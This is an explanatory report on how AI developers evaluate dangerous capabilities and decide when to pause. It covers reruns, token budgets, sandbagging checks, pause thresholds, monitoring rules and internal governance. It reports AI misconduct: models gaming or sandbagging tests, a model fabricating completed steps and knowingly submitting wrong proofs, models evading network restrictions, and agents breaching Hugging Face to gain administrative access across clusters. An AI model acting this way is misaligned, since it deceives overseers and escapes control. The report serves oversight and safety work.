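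Anyone who sees the complete sequence of runs can correct for this, because the probability of a given sequence of passes and failures doesn't depend on why the team stopped. Readers can't do so if the team reports only the success rate or leaves out some runs. METR's rules say that evaluators should not lower the score by choosing which runs to exclude or repeat. If the score is significantly lower after they have removed or redone runs, METR treats that as evidence that somebody is gaming the evaluation.

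The simplest protection is to write down the number of reruns and their budget beforehand, then report every rerun. Cost is seldom a good reason to stop after two. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, an attempt with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. These tasks were shorter than a full network attack, but ten attempts still cost little compared with a day of an evaluation team's time.

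### Changing one condition at a time

By rerunning the task under the same conditions, the team can estimate how often the model passes under those conditions. To learn what the pass depends on, the team has to vary them. It should start by changing only one at a time. If the team shortens the prompt and removes a tool together and the model then fails, it can't tell which change mattered.

AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* outlines such a study. Evaluators establish a baseline, choose a type of analysis, run a small pilot and report both positive and negative results. AISI cites research in which better elicitation improved performance as much as increasing training compute five- to twentyfold would.

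Changing one condition at a time can miss effects that depend on a combination of conditions. A larger token budget, for example, helps little if the model loses track of what it did in the first hour. For its high-budget tests, AISI added a compaction tool, which let models keep track of more of their history within a fixed amount of working memory. After testing each change separately, the team should run the strongest combination it has found. METR recommends that evaluators with several versions of a model or its supporting software use the version that performs best. Averaging results across good and bad set-ups would understate what someone with the good one could do.

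Changes to the prompt need particular care because its wording can affect how much a model cheats as well as how well it performs. If a model stops passing after evaluators add a sentence forbidding contact with outside machines, it may have been cheating before, or it may now be avoiding machines it is allowed to attack. Evaluators can only tell which by reading the new transcripts.

Another condition that is easy to overlook is the number of answers a model may submit. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, AISI's researchers allowed up to 999 submissions per attempt. In one setup, the model learned after each submission whether its answer was right, and in the other it received only an acknowledgement. Repeated submission improved results on every benchmark where they analysed it, and feedback helped most where the model could use it to continue a search. In the invented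 case, no model could guess a long random string in 999 tries. But a model that had copied 200 suspicious strings from files across the network could submit them one by one, and the grader would record a pass if one was correct.

### Token budgets

For long tasks, the token budget alone can determine the result. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no tested model finished "The Last Ones" with a budget below 30 million tokens. If the team in the invented case gave its reruns only 10 million tokens each to save money, the limit could entirely explain ten failures. Ten short attempts may use as many tokens in total as one long attempt, but they never reach the later steps of the attack.

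The token budget had a widespread effect in AISI's cyber tests. Models solved about 8% of the shorter tasks only when AISI raised the budget from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. For the leading models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased AISI's estimate of the time horizon at an 80% success rate from about 2 hours to 14 hours.

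Newer models gain more from large budgets than older ones do, so forecasters who extrapolate from older models on small budgets will underestimate a new model on a large one. To separate the effect of the budget from that of the model, the team can also test an older model on the larger budget. If that model passes too, the surprise was mostly due to the larger budget.

Extra tokens do not help on every task. On HealthBench, a set of medical questions, every model stopped improving within its usual token budget. AISI thinks compute helps most where a model can check its own work, for example by running an exploit to see whether it succeeds. In a network attack, a model gets this feedback at nearly every step.

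### What a real attacker could afford

A developer can spend more on a test than many attackers could spend on an attack, and it may have better tools, so the team should find the lowest budget at which the model still passes. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* recommends looking at results at high budgets, which show what well-resourced attackers could achieve, and at low budgets, which show how many others could do the same.

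Irregular, a company that worked with AISI on the cyber tests, proposes measuring the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. At $60 an attempt, a model that succeeds in 3 of 10 attempts costs $200 per success, and one that succeeds in 1 of 10 costs $600. This figure is high when the token budget is too small for the model to finish, falls as the budget grows, and rises again once the extra tokens mostly prolong attempts that have already gone wrong. AISI suggests looking for the budget at which the cost per success is lowest. Even a rare success can be cheap enough to matter, and it will become cheaper as token prices fall.

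AISI notes that besides money, attackers also differ in their skill at elicitation and in the expertise needed to write good prompts and judge the answers. The team could ask someone who did not build the test to repeat it with publicly available software and a short, plain prompt. If the model passes only with the developer's private tools, ordinary users are less of a worry, although someone who stole the model could build similar tools.

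Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* calls this kind of work "human-bounding" elicitation, because the developer's testers stand in for a human adversary who adapts the model for a dangerous task. The testers establish an upper bound only if they get at least as much out of the model as the adversary would.

### Safeguards and checkpoints

A dangerous model looks weak when it refuses tasks, but according to METR a small amount of further training can remove the refusals. Developers therefore keep "helpful-only" versions of a model, which lack the usual safeguards. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari et al., 2026) says that Anthropic used helpful-only versions of Mythos Preview to measure its raw abilities in tests of influence operations and safeguard evasion. For the evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR both the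 final checkpoint and a version it called "railfree".

A test of the released version, with its safeguards on, estimates what a customer could do with it today. A test of the helpful-only version better estimates what a thief, a malicious employee, or a customer who gets around the safeguards could do. If the pass in the invented case came from a helpful-only version, a failure by the standard version would show that the safeguards work on this prompt, but it would not refute the pass.

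The team should also test the checkpoints saved just before and after the one that passed. If the earlier checkpoint completes most of the attack and the later one finishes it, the pass fits a pattern of steady improvement. A pass between two checkpoints that both fail early in the attack looks more like an accident, but this isn't proof, since newer models sometimes lose abilities. AISI found that they did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the test suite.

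Comparisons with other companies' models can also depend on which checkpoint is used. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports that some sceptics pointed to GPT-5.5, which is on par with Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks. GPT-5.5 finished "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10 attempts, which equals the earlier Mythos Preview checkpoint's result and is half the newer one's.

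### Looking for sandbagging

Reruns may also fail because the model is deliberately underperforming. A model that predicts that passing will lead to restrictions has a reason to do badly the next time. The earlier failures on which the team based its forecast may also have been deliberate.

Anthropic checked Claude Opus 4.6 for sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes its account from the system card, the document in which a developer describes a model's testing. Anthropic randomly sampled 1,000 dangerous-capability evaluation transcripts from the final model, a helpful-only snapshot and two partly trained snapshots. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave each transcript a sandbagging score, which covered refusal, deliberate inaccuracy, low helpfulness or any sign that the model had considered these, and a separate score for anything else that seemed concerning.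 A researcher reviewed the grader's responses wherever the sandbagging score was above zero or the concern score was at least 3 out of 10. Anthropic found no explicit sandbagging. It also examined cases in which a later checkpoint scored much worse than an earlier one, and found no serious problem.

If Sonnet 4.5 had missed no explicit sandbagging, finding none in a sample of 1,000 transcripts would put the overall rate below about 0.3% with 95% confidence. The rate on a single task could still be much higher. If the sample came from 20,000 transcripts, of which ten concerned a simulated network attack, it would include an average of only 0.5 transcripts of that attack. Anthropic also says that subtle sandbagging could easily go undetected if the model did not put it into words. A team that suspects sandbagging on one task should read all the transcripts of that task.

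thezvi thinks that a better defence is to compare related abilities. If a model's results on dangerous biology tasks don't fit its results on similar harmless ones, someone should ask why. In the invented case, the team could test whether the model can administer a server, find a file on an unfamiliar machine and repair a broken login system. A model that does all of this well but fails the first step of the attack may be holding back.

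Comparing a model's scores on tasks of similar difficulty can also expose a false pass. METR treats a much better score on one of them as a warning sign. But a mismatch is only a reason to investigate, because models' abilities are uneven. AISI notes that they struggle with some tasks that people do quickly, and easily complete others that people find hard.

METR suggests checking the elicitation procedure on a "password-locked" model, which researchers have trained to hide an ability unless the prompt contains a password. If the procedure cannot recover an ability that the researchers know is there, it could also miss one that a model hides without having been deliberately trained to. Redwood Research describes another approach, in which the developer builds a stand-in model to represent, on pessimistic assumptions, how an untrusted model might behave once in use. The developer can then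 test the stand-in without relying on the untrusted model to perform at its best.

A model that tries to manipulate a test may do it badly. Forkast reports that when Apollo, an outside evaluator, assessed GPT-5.6 Sol, the model tried to game the test, but in about 70% of the samples it was completely wrong about what the test measured. Such a model might deliberately do worse on a harmless task and show its full ability on the dangerous one. An odd pattern of scores can therefore indicate attempted sandbagging even when the attempt failed.

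All of these checks take time, and outside evaluators often get very little. AISI had three working days with an early snapshot of Opus 4.6, according to thezvi. That is enough time to run many automated tests, but hardly enough to vary each condition and examine the results.

### From the task to real-world harm

A pass that holds up under these checks shows that the model can do the task, but not how much this would help someone cause harm. For a network attack, the team can get a better estimate by making the simulation more realistic. AISI plans new simulated networks with active monitoring, software that detects intrusions on individual machines, and a real-time response to attacks. A model that still reached the database under those conditions would be far more concerning than one that did so on an undefended network.

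In biology the gap is wider, because a person usually has to carry out the model's advice by hand. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested how much of a model's apparent skill remains after this step in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to use AI models as well as the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants had up to 39 four-hour sessions to attempt five tasks without human guidance. Together, the tasks modelled the creation of a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

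The main outcome was whether participants completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) did. Models had been outperforming experts on biology benchmarks, so anyone who took those scores as a measure of practical help would have expected the AI group to do much better.

The trial cannot show that the models gave no help. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut novices' success rate to about a quarter or more than doubled it. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would succeed. With so few successes, they calculate that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. As with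 five failed reruns, the lack of a clear effect is weak evidence against a modest one.

The other results point towards some benefit. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, against 55.3% of the internet group, and did so about six days sooner. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked, more people in the AI group reached the step than in the internet group. A statistical model that combined the tasks estimated that AI raised success on a typical task by a factor of about 1.4, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Hong and colleagues built this model after the low completion rates were clear, so it deserves less weight than the outcome they had registered in advance.

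The participants may also have used the models less effectively than they could have. They had four hours of training with the models, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image. For the DNA task, the models often produced incorrect sequences and recommended the wrong materials, errors that a novice would struggle to notice. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. But people who used the models more did not do better at growing cells, so more use of the same kind might not have changed the result.

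Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst-case estimate. The models had no safety classifiers, so blocked answers do not explain the result, but the participants were novices without specialised tools. The trial also left out much of what a real project would require, including obtaining the materials, setting up a laboratory and joining the separate tasks into one continuous process. Most of the models were available by June 2025, and GPT-5 became available only in the trial's last weeks.

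A developer whose new model unexpectedly passes a biology test in late 2026 can cite the trial as a reason not to equate a test score with practical help, but not as evidence that the new model is safe. That would require a trial of the new model, preferably one that also includes the old one. Delaney and colleagues describe a comparison of this kind that Anthropic ran for Mythos Preview. In a trial on virology protocols, Anthropic compared people using a helpful-only version of the new model with people using Opus 4.6 and people who had no AI help. This design measures what the new model adds to one already in use, but not whether someone could carry out the resulting protocol in a laboratory.

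The developer would also have to decide how much added help is too much. Hong and colleagues' credible interval includes the possibility that even the models of mid-2025 make novices about two and a half times as likely to succeed at a typical task.

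## When to give notice, pause work or raise the alarm while checks continue

A laboratory trial like Hong and colleagues' takes months, and the team in the invented case could need several days just to rebuild the simulated network and rerun the attack. Meanwhile, somebody has to decide what to do with the model. The team may be right to act on a result it thinks is probably false if a needless precaution would do much less harm than a missed danger.

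### Comparing the two errors

Let p be the probability that the danger is real, C the cost of acting on a pass that turns out to be false, and L the loss from not acting on one that turns out to be genuine. If the team acts, it wastes C with probability 1 − p, so its expected loss is (1 − p) × C. If it does nothing, its expected loss is p × L. Acting is the better choice when

p × L > (1 − p) × C, or equivalently p > C / (C + L).

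The formula leaves out the cost of acting on a genuine pass, because the developer would have to do that work sooner or later.

Only the ratio of C to L matters, so the team can measure both in any unit. Suppose L is 50 and C is 1 for a short pause. The pause is worth ordering if p is above 1/51, or about 2%. If C is 100 for a company-wide alarm, p has to be above 100/150, or about 67%. A provisional notice takes a few people a few minutes to read, so its C might be 0.1. It is then worth sending whenever p is above about 0.2%, which covers almost any unexpected pass.

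In the invented case, the probability is about 39% after one recorded pass. The team should send its notice and ask for a pause straight away, but it doesn't yet have grounds for an alarm. A second pass on the rebuilt network would raise the probability to about 88%, enough for the alarm, provided the new network lacks whatever might have caused a false pass on the old one.

The original forecast of 5% was also above 2%, so on these numbers the developer already had reason to keep the model away from risky work until the test results came in.

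A pause need only cover the activities that could do damage while the checks go on. The team might ask colleagues to stop using the checkpoint as an agent on company systems while continuing its own reruns in isolation. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused its frontier models on research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It fairly quickly restored code execution in a more limited and secure form, then decided workload by workload what could resume.

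### Where the numbers can mislead

Nobody knows C and L in advance, and they can be hard to establish even afterwards. In August, Fortune (2026) reported experts' estimates that OpenAI had spent between $4 million and $15 million on computing to investigate the Hugging Face hack, almost a fourfold range for one part of the cost. The table shows how far the probability thresholds move if the true loss is one-fifth or five times the team's guess.

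| Action | Cost if the pass is false | Threshold if L is 10 | Threshold if L is 50 | Threshold if L is 250 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provisional notice | 0.1 | 1% | 0.2% | 0.04% |
| Short pause | 1 | 9% | 2% | 0.4% |
| Company-wide alarm | 100 | 91% | 67% | 29% |

At 39%, the notice and the pause are justified in every column, so the team can order both without first agreeing on the exact loss. Whether to raise the alarm depends far more on the loss. The first pass alone justifies it if L is 250, but even 88% is not enough if L is 10.

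A developer could arrive at the lower figure for L through an honest estimate or by ignoring outsiders' losses. If it would bear only a fifth of the loss and counts only that share, it will use the thresholds for an L of 10 and wait too long.

The team can also justify using a smaller L for the alarm than for the pause. If the pause already prevents 40 of the 50 units of loss, the alarm can prevent only the other 10. Good containment therefore gives the team more time to check before it raises the alarm. The team has less time if the danger extends beyond the paused work, for example because another team is already using a similar checkpoint.

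A team can also easily put the wrong probability into the formula. The 39% and 88% are only the probabilities that the model can complete the simulated attack. If the team thinks there is an even chance that a model with this ability could also harm a real company, the figures fall to about 20% and 44%. Pausing is still clearly worthwhile, but raising the alarm now requires better evidence about defended networks as well as a second pass.

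False alarms also make later ones more harmful. A team that pauses work whenever p is exactly 2% will be wrong 49 times for every time it is right. Under the formula, those pauses are still justified because 49 needless ones do slightly less harm than one missed danger, but colleagues may stop cooperating well before the forty-ninth. If the loss of goodwill triples the harm done by a pause, the threshold rises to about 6%. The team should still pause after the first pass, but the 5% forecast would no longer justify holding back an untested model.

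The loss can also grow while the team is checking. According to OpenAI's technical report on the July incident, the company's agents went from running code in one Hugging Face worker to administrative access across several clusters in under 13 hours. If a loss of 50 builds up evenly over 13 hours and has a probability of 39%, each hour of waiting adds an expected loss of about 1.5. That is more than the total loss from the short pause, so the team should pause before reading the transcript.

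The longer a pause lasts, the greater the loss. If each day adds a loss of 1, a developer needs a probability above 14/64, or about 22%, to justify committing to a full fortnight. It can avoid that commitment by deciding each day whether another day's pause is worth the loss.

### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

In August 2026, OpenAI announced a rule that makes a pause the expected response to an unresolved alert. Automated detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token and pass possible problems to slower, more expensive AI investigators. The investigators check the model's actions and available reasoning for signs of unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour or attempts to defeat safeguards. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers.

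OpenAI aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes after the monitoring system flags concerning activity. For the most severe alerts, such as a likely violation of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams at any hour. If they cannot conclusively determine within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The activity could therefore continue for an hour after the system flags it.

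A September article in Fortune (2026) describes the pause as automatic and says Anthropic has built a similar tool. In OpenAI's own account, however, people order the pause. OpenAI was still working on a way to end evaluations automatically if nobody responds to the alert.

The monitoring requirement covers all reinforcement learning (training by trial and error for a reward) and all evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For Astra, it also covers all other tool use. OpenAI says that its current system, which it expanded after it knew what had gone wrong, would have paged the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face.

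A fast response to alerts helps only after a person or system notices the problem. The office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US House of Representatives, points out in a letter that, by Anthropic's own account, the company's earliest incident happened in April 2026 and went undetected for roughly three months. Once Anthropic began reviewing its transcripts on 23 July, it found runs in which Claude may have reached the internet and stopped all cyber evaluations the same day.

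OpenAI wrote its rule for misbehaviour, where the model may be doing damage when the alert goes out. A surprising pass often comes to light only after the run has ended, and it is less urgent if nobody is using the checkpoint. Half an hour is also too short to read a transcript of tens of millions of tokens. But if the same model is already working as an agent inside the company, the team has good reason to keep to something like OpenAI's time limit.

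An evaluation team can adopt the same default, under which risky uses of the model stop unless someone shows, by a deadline suited to the situation, that the pass is false. This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue. The team also needs someone on call with the authority to order the pause.

A pause is harder to lift after a capability result than after a misbehaviour alert. Staff can usually let work resume once they show that an alert was false, but an evaluation team that shows a pass was false still doesn't know whether the model has the ability. Suppose the team finds that the model copied the secret string from a backup file. Its estimate of the chance that the model has the ability returns to 5%, still above the 2% threshold for a pause, so it needs to repair the test and run it again. If a capable model would pass 60% of the time, as in the earlier calculation, two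 failures on the repaired test would bring the estimate below 1%.

If the team finds no fault, the original pass still counts as evidence. Four consecutive failed reruns would then lower the estimate from 39% to about 2%, again assuming a 60% pass rate.

### A day's review before internal use

Anthropic introduced a review for Claude Mythos Preview that would take place whether or not an alert had been raised. It had let staff use earlier models internally as soon as evaluations during training suggested that a snapshot was ready. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic kept the first deployable version out of agentic tools such as Claude Code, its coding agent, for 24 hours and limited access to a small testing group.

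During that day, specialists in alignment, security and interpretability (the study of a model's internal workings) ran about a dozen sets of checks in parallel. They tested for sandbagging, for the ability to evade safeguards, and for attempts by the model to steal its own weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). They also replayed a week of real internal coding requests to see how the model would respond. The team combined its findings into one recommendation, which research leaders reviewed before they allowed agentic use.

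The review took place before internal use because a model can cause harm long before its release. Delaney and colleagues note that an early version of Mythos Preview was available inside Anthropic from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the public announcement. Models used internally often have access to code, training systems and security controls that a customer's copy would never have.

The reviewers found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals and recommended going ahead. They noticed that the model sometimes fabricated completed steps and knowingly submitted incorrect proofs. But Anthropic says the review missed the most concerning behaviours the company eventually saw, which emerged only through monitored internal use.

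It gives several reasons. The automated auditor had trouble imitating very long working sessions, and a small testing group could not reproduce the variety of ordinary use. The short deadline encouraged staff to concentrate on blatant failures. Many of the worst behaviours were also rare. In a separate review of training transcripts, Anthropic found that the model got around network restrictions in about 0.01% of episodes. A random sample of 1,000 episodes would have about a 10% chance of containing at least one such case.

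More elaborate testing before release has also missed problems. After investigating its cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release auditing had not warned it of misalignment as severe as the incidents revealed. The 24-hour review is still useful for catching obvious dangers before a model gets broad access. A clean result should lower p somewhat, but the developer should keep monitoring. Anthropic plans to repeat the review for future models, with practice runs on earlier snapshots and more tests in the software its staff use.

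After an unexpected capability result, the team could spend a similar day rerunning the attack, searching for leaks and having an outsider read the transcript. But Anthropic's review was mainly about how the model behaves, so its length doesn't show how long a team needs to establish what a model can do.

### What months of checking can miss

Longer checks can also fail if they all depend on the same faulty equipment. In September 2011, physicists on the OPERA experiment announced that subatomic particles called neutrinos had apparently travelled faster than light. The neutrinos had travelled about 730 km through the Earth, from CERN, near Geneva, to a detector in Italy, and seemed to arrive about 60 nanoseconds too early. The physicists had gathered data over three years and spent months looking for a mistake. The effect was about six times their estimated uncertainty, so random variation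 was very unlikely to explain it.

That autumn the team repeated the measurement with much shorter pulses of particles. This removed one suspected source of error, but the neutrinos still seemed to arrive about 60 nanoseconds early. Early in 2012, they found a badly connected optical fibre in their timing system and a second fault in a clock. A separate detector in the same underground laboratory then found no sign that neutrinos travelled faster than light.

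Collecting more data had reduced the random error, and changing the pulses had tested one possible fault, but every measurement had relied on the same fibre, which was the physicists' equivalent of the secret string in the backup file.

The OPERA physicists presented their result as a puzzle and asked others to help find the error. Their announcement was closer to a provisional notice than to an alarm, although much of the press treated it as a challenge to Einstein. A provisional notice about a model is less likely to be misread in this way if it goes to a few named people who know what it means.

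The physicists could also spend another six months checking their cables without anyone coming to harm, even if neutrinos really did travel faster than light. For a model that may be able to attack real networks, L is much larger, and the developer may need to act long before it has comparable evidence.

### Acting because a threshold cannot be ruled out

Some developers use precautionary designation, which means they apply the safeguards for a capability threshold before they have established that a model has reached it. Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. The threshold was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training obtain, produce or deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Models that reach it require AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, which are measures against misuse and theft of the model.

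Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) says that the company had not determined whether Claude Opus 4 needed the protections when it activated them. It could not rule it out, because the model did clearly better than Claude Sonnet 3.7 on some tests related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Some outside testers also reported that the model was qualitatively different from any they had tested before. Anthropic adds that a model's status takes longer to determine as the model approaches a threshold, so a developer that waits for certainty will tend to wait longer as the risk increases.

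Anthropic explains that its policy required the higher standard for a model that had reached the threshold and also for one that it had not yet found to be sufficiently far below it. The company could still rule out the threshold for some models. Claude Sonnet 4 improved more modestly on the same evaluations, and Anthropic judged that it did not approach the threshold.

Anthropic's preparation made the decision easier. After releasing Sonnet 3.7, it had chosen to build stronger protections for its next, most advanced model whether or not they proved necessary, because it wanted to have them ready in time and to learn from using them. The protections included filters that block a narrow range of harmful answers and more than 100 security controls. The filters use some extra computing power and occasionally block legitimate questions, but Anthropic could remove or adjust the protections if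 it later concluded that Opus 4 was below the threshold. A developer without safeguards ready would have to choose between delaying the release and accepting the risk.

Precaution is harder to sustain when it applies to every new model. When Anthropic assessed Claude Opus 4.6, it found that confidently ruling out another of its thresholds was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgements than it would have liked. It still concluded that the model did not cross that threshold, but it also published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, as it had promised to do for all models clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. Readers learn more from such a report than from another statement that the developer is unsure.

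OpenAI used the same kind of reasoning for Astra, and acted faster. Its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, drew on evaluations from the previous few days and expert assessments. OpenAI had concluded only the night before that it could not rule out the Critical level. It immediately began pausing internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, and introduced monitoring for risky actions wherever the model worked as an agent. Eleven days later, a significant number of these workloads were still paused, and OpenAI was moving safety and alignment work to the more secure systems first.

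The evidence became stronger over the following weeks. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether models can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers, so it built a new test from 20 more recently disclosed serious flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and also used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led tests, it broke out of a well-protected browser and gained full control of a well-protected operating system from an ordinary user account.

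If OpenAI had waited until 1 September, when it announced that Astra met the Critical threshold, it would have tightened its controls 25 days later than it did. Its early judgement about Astra was correct, but one case does not show how often such judgements will be right. Even if it had been wrong, OpenAI would have had better security for its next model.

OpenAI resumed some work before it had settled the question. After the Hugging Face incident, it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and had paused its largest planned run for longer. It restarted that run on 28 August because the new safety and security requirements were in place, four days before it announced that Astra was at the Critical level. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member quoted in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), had argued that slowing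 down should mean taking "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, with no fixed length of delay.

Better safeguards can justify ending a pause even if the danger is almost certainly real, because they reduce the loss that further waiting would prevent. If that loss falls from 50 to 0.05, a pause with a downside of 1 is worthwhile only when p is above 95%. This reasoning depends on the developer being right about its safeguards, and it has a commercial interest in thinking them good enough. OpenAI itself judged its new requirements sufficient to restart the large run, and it was still holding back some smaller experimental runs on 1 September.

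## Who inside the developer is told and who decides

An evaluation team can rerun a task and send a notice, but it usually lacks the authority to stop other teams from using the model, decide that the model has reached a threshold, or hold back a release. More senior people make those decisions, and they depend on what the team tells them.

### The rules in force

Developers publish safety frameworks that set their capability thresholds and describe who does what. OpenAI has two. Its Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, defines the High and Critical levels, and its *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, explains how the company meets newer legal requirements. OpenAI (2026) called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks when it announced the newer framework.

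By 18 August OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). It does not appear to have published a replacement, and it still relied on the framework when it designated Astra two weeks later. OpenAI has since begun to require a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and another before release. It says its Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of safety leaders, "may" review the conclusions, so the group's involvement sounds optional.

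It is less clear who now does the work of OpenAI's Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. Infobae's *OpenAI elimina el equipo dedicado a analizar los riesgos de su inteligencia artificial* (2026) relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI dissolved the team in late July and spread its duties across other teams, including those for cybersecurity and biosecurity. The team's head, Dylan Scandinaro, reportedly moved to work on AI systems that can improve themselves. OpenAI denies disbanding the team. A spokesperson says in ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026) that the company's research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety.

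On either account, a surprising result on a network attack would probably go first to the cybersecurity specialists. No one person below Jain seems to be responsible for a result that involves both hacking and biology. In July, *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* (Chen, 2026) reported that the departing head's role would pass to an executive in charge of both research and safety. Someone with both jobs is responsible for ordering a pause and for the research it delays.

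Meta has published a second version of its rules, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail who did what under the Anthropic and Google DeepMind frameworks it assesses. It covers version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic replaced in February 2026, so some of the Anthropic roles below may have changed.

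### From the evaluation lead to the board

The evaluation lead receives the recorded pass and can order reruns and send the provisional notice. At Meta, evaluators can also compare the result with a stated expectation. For each new model, the company chooses a "reference class" of similar models, tracks the new model against it and uses the comparison to decide when further evaluations are needed. Findings at any stage may prompt discussion in a central review that involves senior decision-makers.

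If the lead prefers to wait and a team member disagrees, the team member needs someone else to report to. Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, staff could anonymously report possible breaches of the policy to the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive who oversaw it. Reports about that officer's conduct could go to the board. Meta is developing a channel for reports of non-compliance and of serious dangers to the public. All reports will go to its internal governance function, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk, apparently even if they concern one of those two officers. But these channels mostly deal with broken rules, and a lead who waits a week to mention an unexplained pass breaks no rule unless the developer has set a deadline for mentioning it.

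Safety and security staff come next. Automated alerts, employee reports and outside complaints can each trigger OpenAI's AI Safety Incident Response Plan. Staff then decide whether the event is a safety incident, how severe it is and which teams to notify, and response teams can contain it. Under OpenAI's 30-minute rule for flagged misbehaviour, a pause is the expected outcome if staff remain unsure. In the invented case, security staff need to know which checkpoint passed, where copies are running and what they can reach. Security staff can restrict access without judging whether the pass is genuine. If they disagree with the evaluators about a short pause, it makes sense to pause until someone senior decides, because a delay of a few hours does little harm.

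At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group receives a Capabilities Report with the evaluators' findings and a Safeguards Report on the planned protections. The group assesses which threshold, if any, the model has reached and recommends what to do, but it cannot order a pause. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, management makes the final decision. The framework also lets management decide without the group. Stelling and colleagues gave OpenAI 90% for having such a committee but only 50% for having people who can challenge management.

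Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, similar reports went to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who made the decisions. Anthropic asked for internal and outside feedback but had no standing committee like OpenAI's. The officer also approved training and deployment decisions, and Stelling and colleagues could not tell whether the officer was meant to make decisions or check other people's. An officer who has approved a training run may be slow to accept that a surprising result should interrupt it.

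At Meta, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk assign the risk level, based on tests of the model without its safeguards. Either can ask for more testing or require more protections. The Chief AI Officer must approve deployment, and the director works under that officer, so the officer would presumably prevail if they disagreed. Google DeepMind has internal safety councils, but Stelling and colleagues found that its framework refers only to "appropriate corporate governance bodies", so outsiders cannot tell who decides whether a model has reached a threshold.

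The chief executive, or whoever holds the equivalent authority, can halt work across the company. A one-page summary would be more useful to that person than a long transcript, if it states what the evaluators believe, how sure they are, what they want done and how much damage a day's delay could allow. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies' frameworks describe actions such as pausing development with phrases like "may consider", and do not make clear who makes the final decision or has a veto.

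If OpenAI's management rejects the Safety Advisory Group's advice, the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board can review the decision and demand reports. The board can then reverse it or require a different course. A separate board in Ireland oversees these risks for the purposes of EU rules. Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body outside the board, received the capability and safeguards reports. Anthropic also sent the trust the deployment decision and any feedback on it before going ahead, and consulted the trust on changes to the policy. Meta's board oversees product and regulatory compliance.

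Directors can reverse a decision only if they hear about it, and they may not know that anyone objected. A developer could attach any written dissent to every recommendation, so that the chief executive and the board both see it.

### Threshold findings and unconfirmed surprises

Most of these duties concern a finding that a model has reached a threshold. Amazon's is unusually specific about who must be told. According to Stelling and colleagues, if an evaluation exceeds one of Amazon's critical thresholds, the team that tests for them must report it to the senior vice-president for the model development team, the chief security officer and legal counsel.

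OpenAI explains that passing an evaluation does not establish that a model has reached a threshold, and that it also looks at evidence such as expert testing and outside evaluations. That is sensible, but its governance framework does not require it to tell anyone about a surprising, unchecked pass while it gathers this evidence. Its incident plan might cover such a pass if staff decide that it is a safety incident. The framework applies to models that OpenAI has released and, in some cases, to models it uses internally, so it may not cover a half-trained checkpoint like the one in the invented case.

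This gap weakens OpenAI's practice of treating a threshold as crossed when the company cannot rule out that it has been. The people who make that judgement need to hear about doubts early, including the doubt that an unexpected pass should raise.

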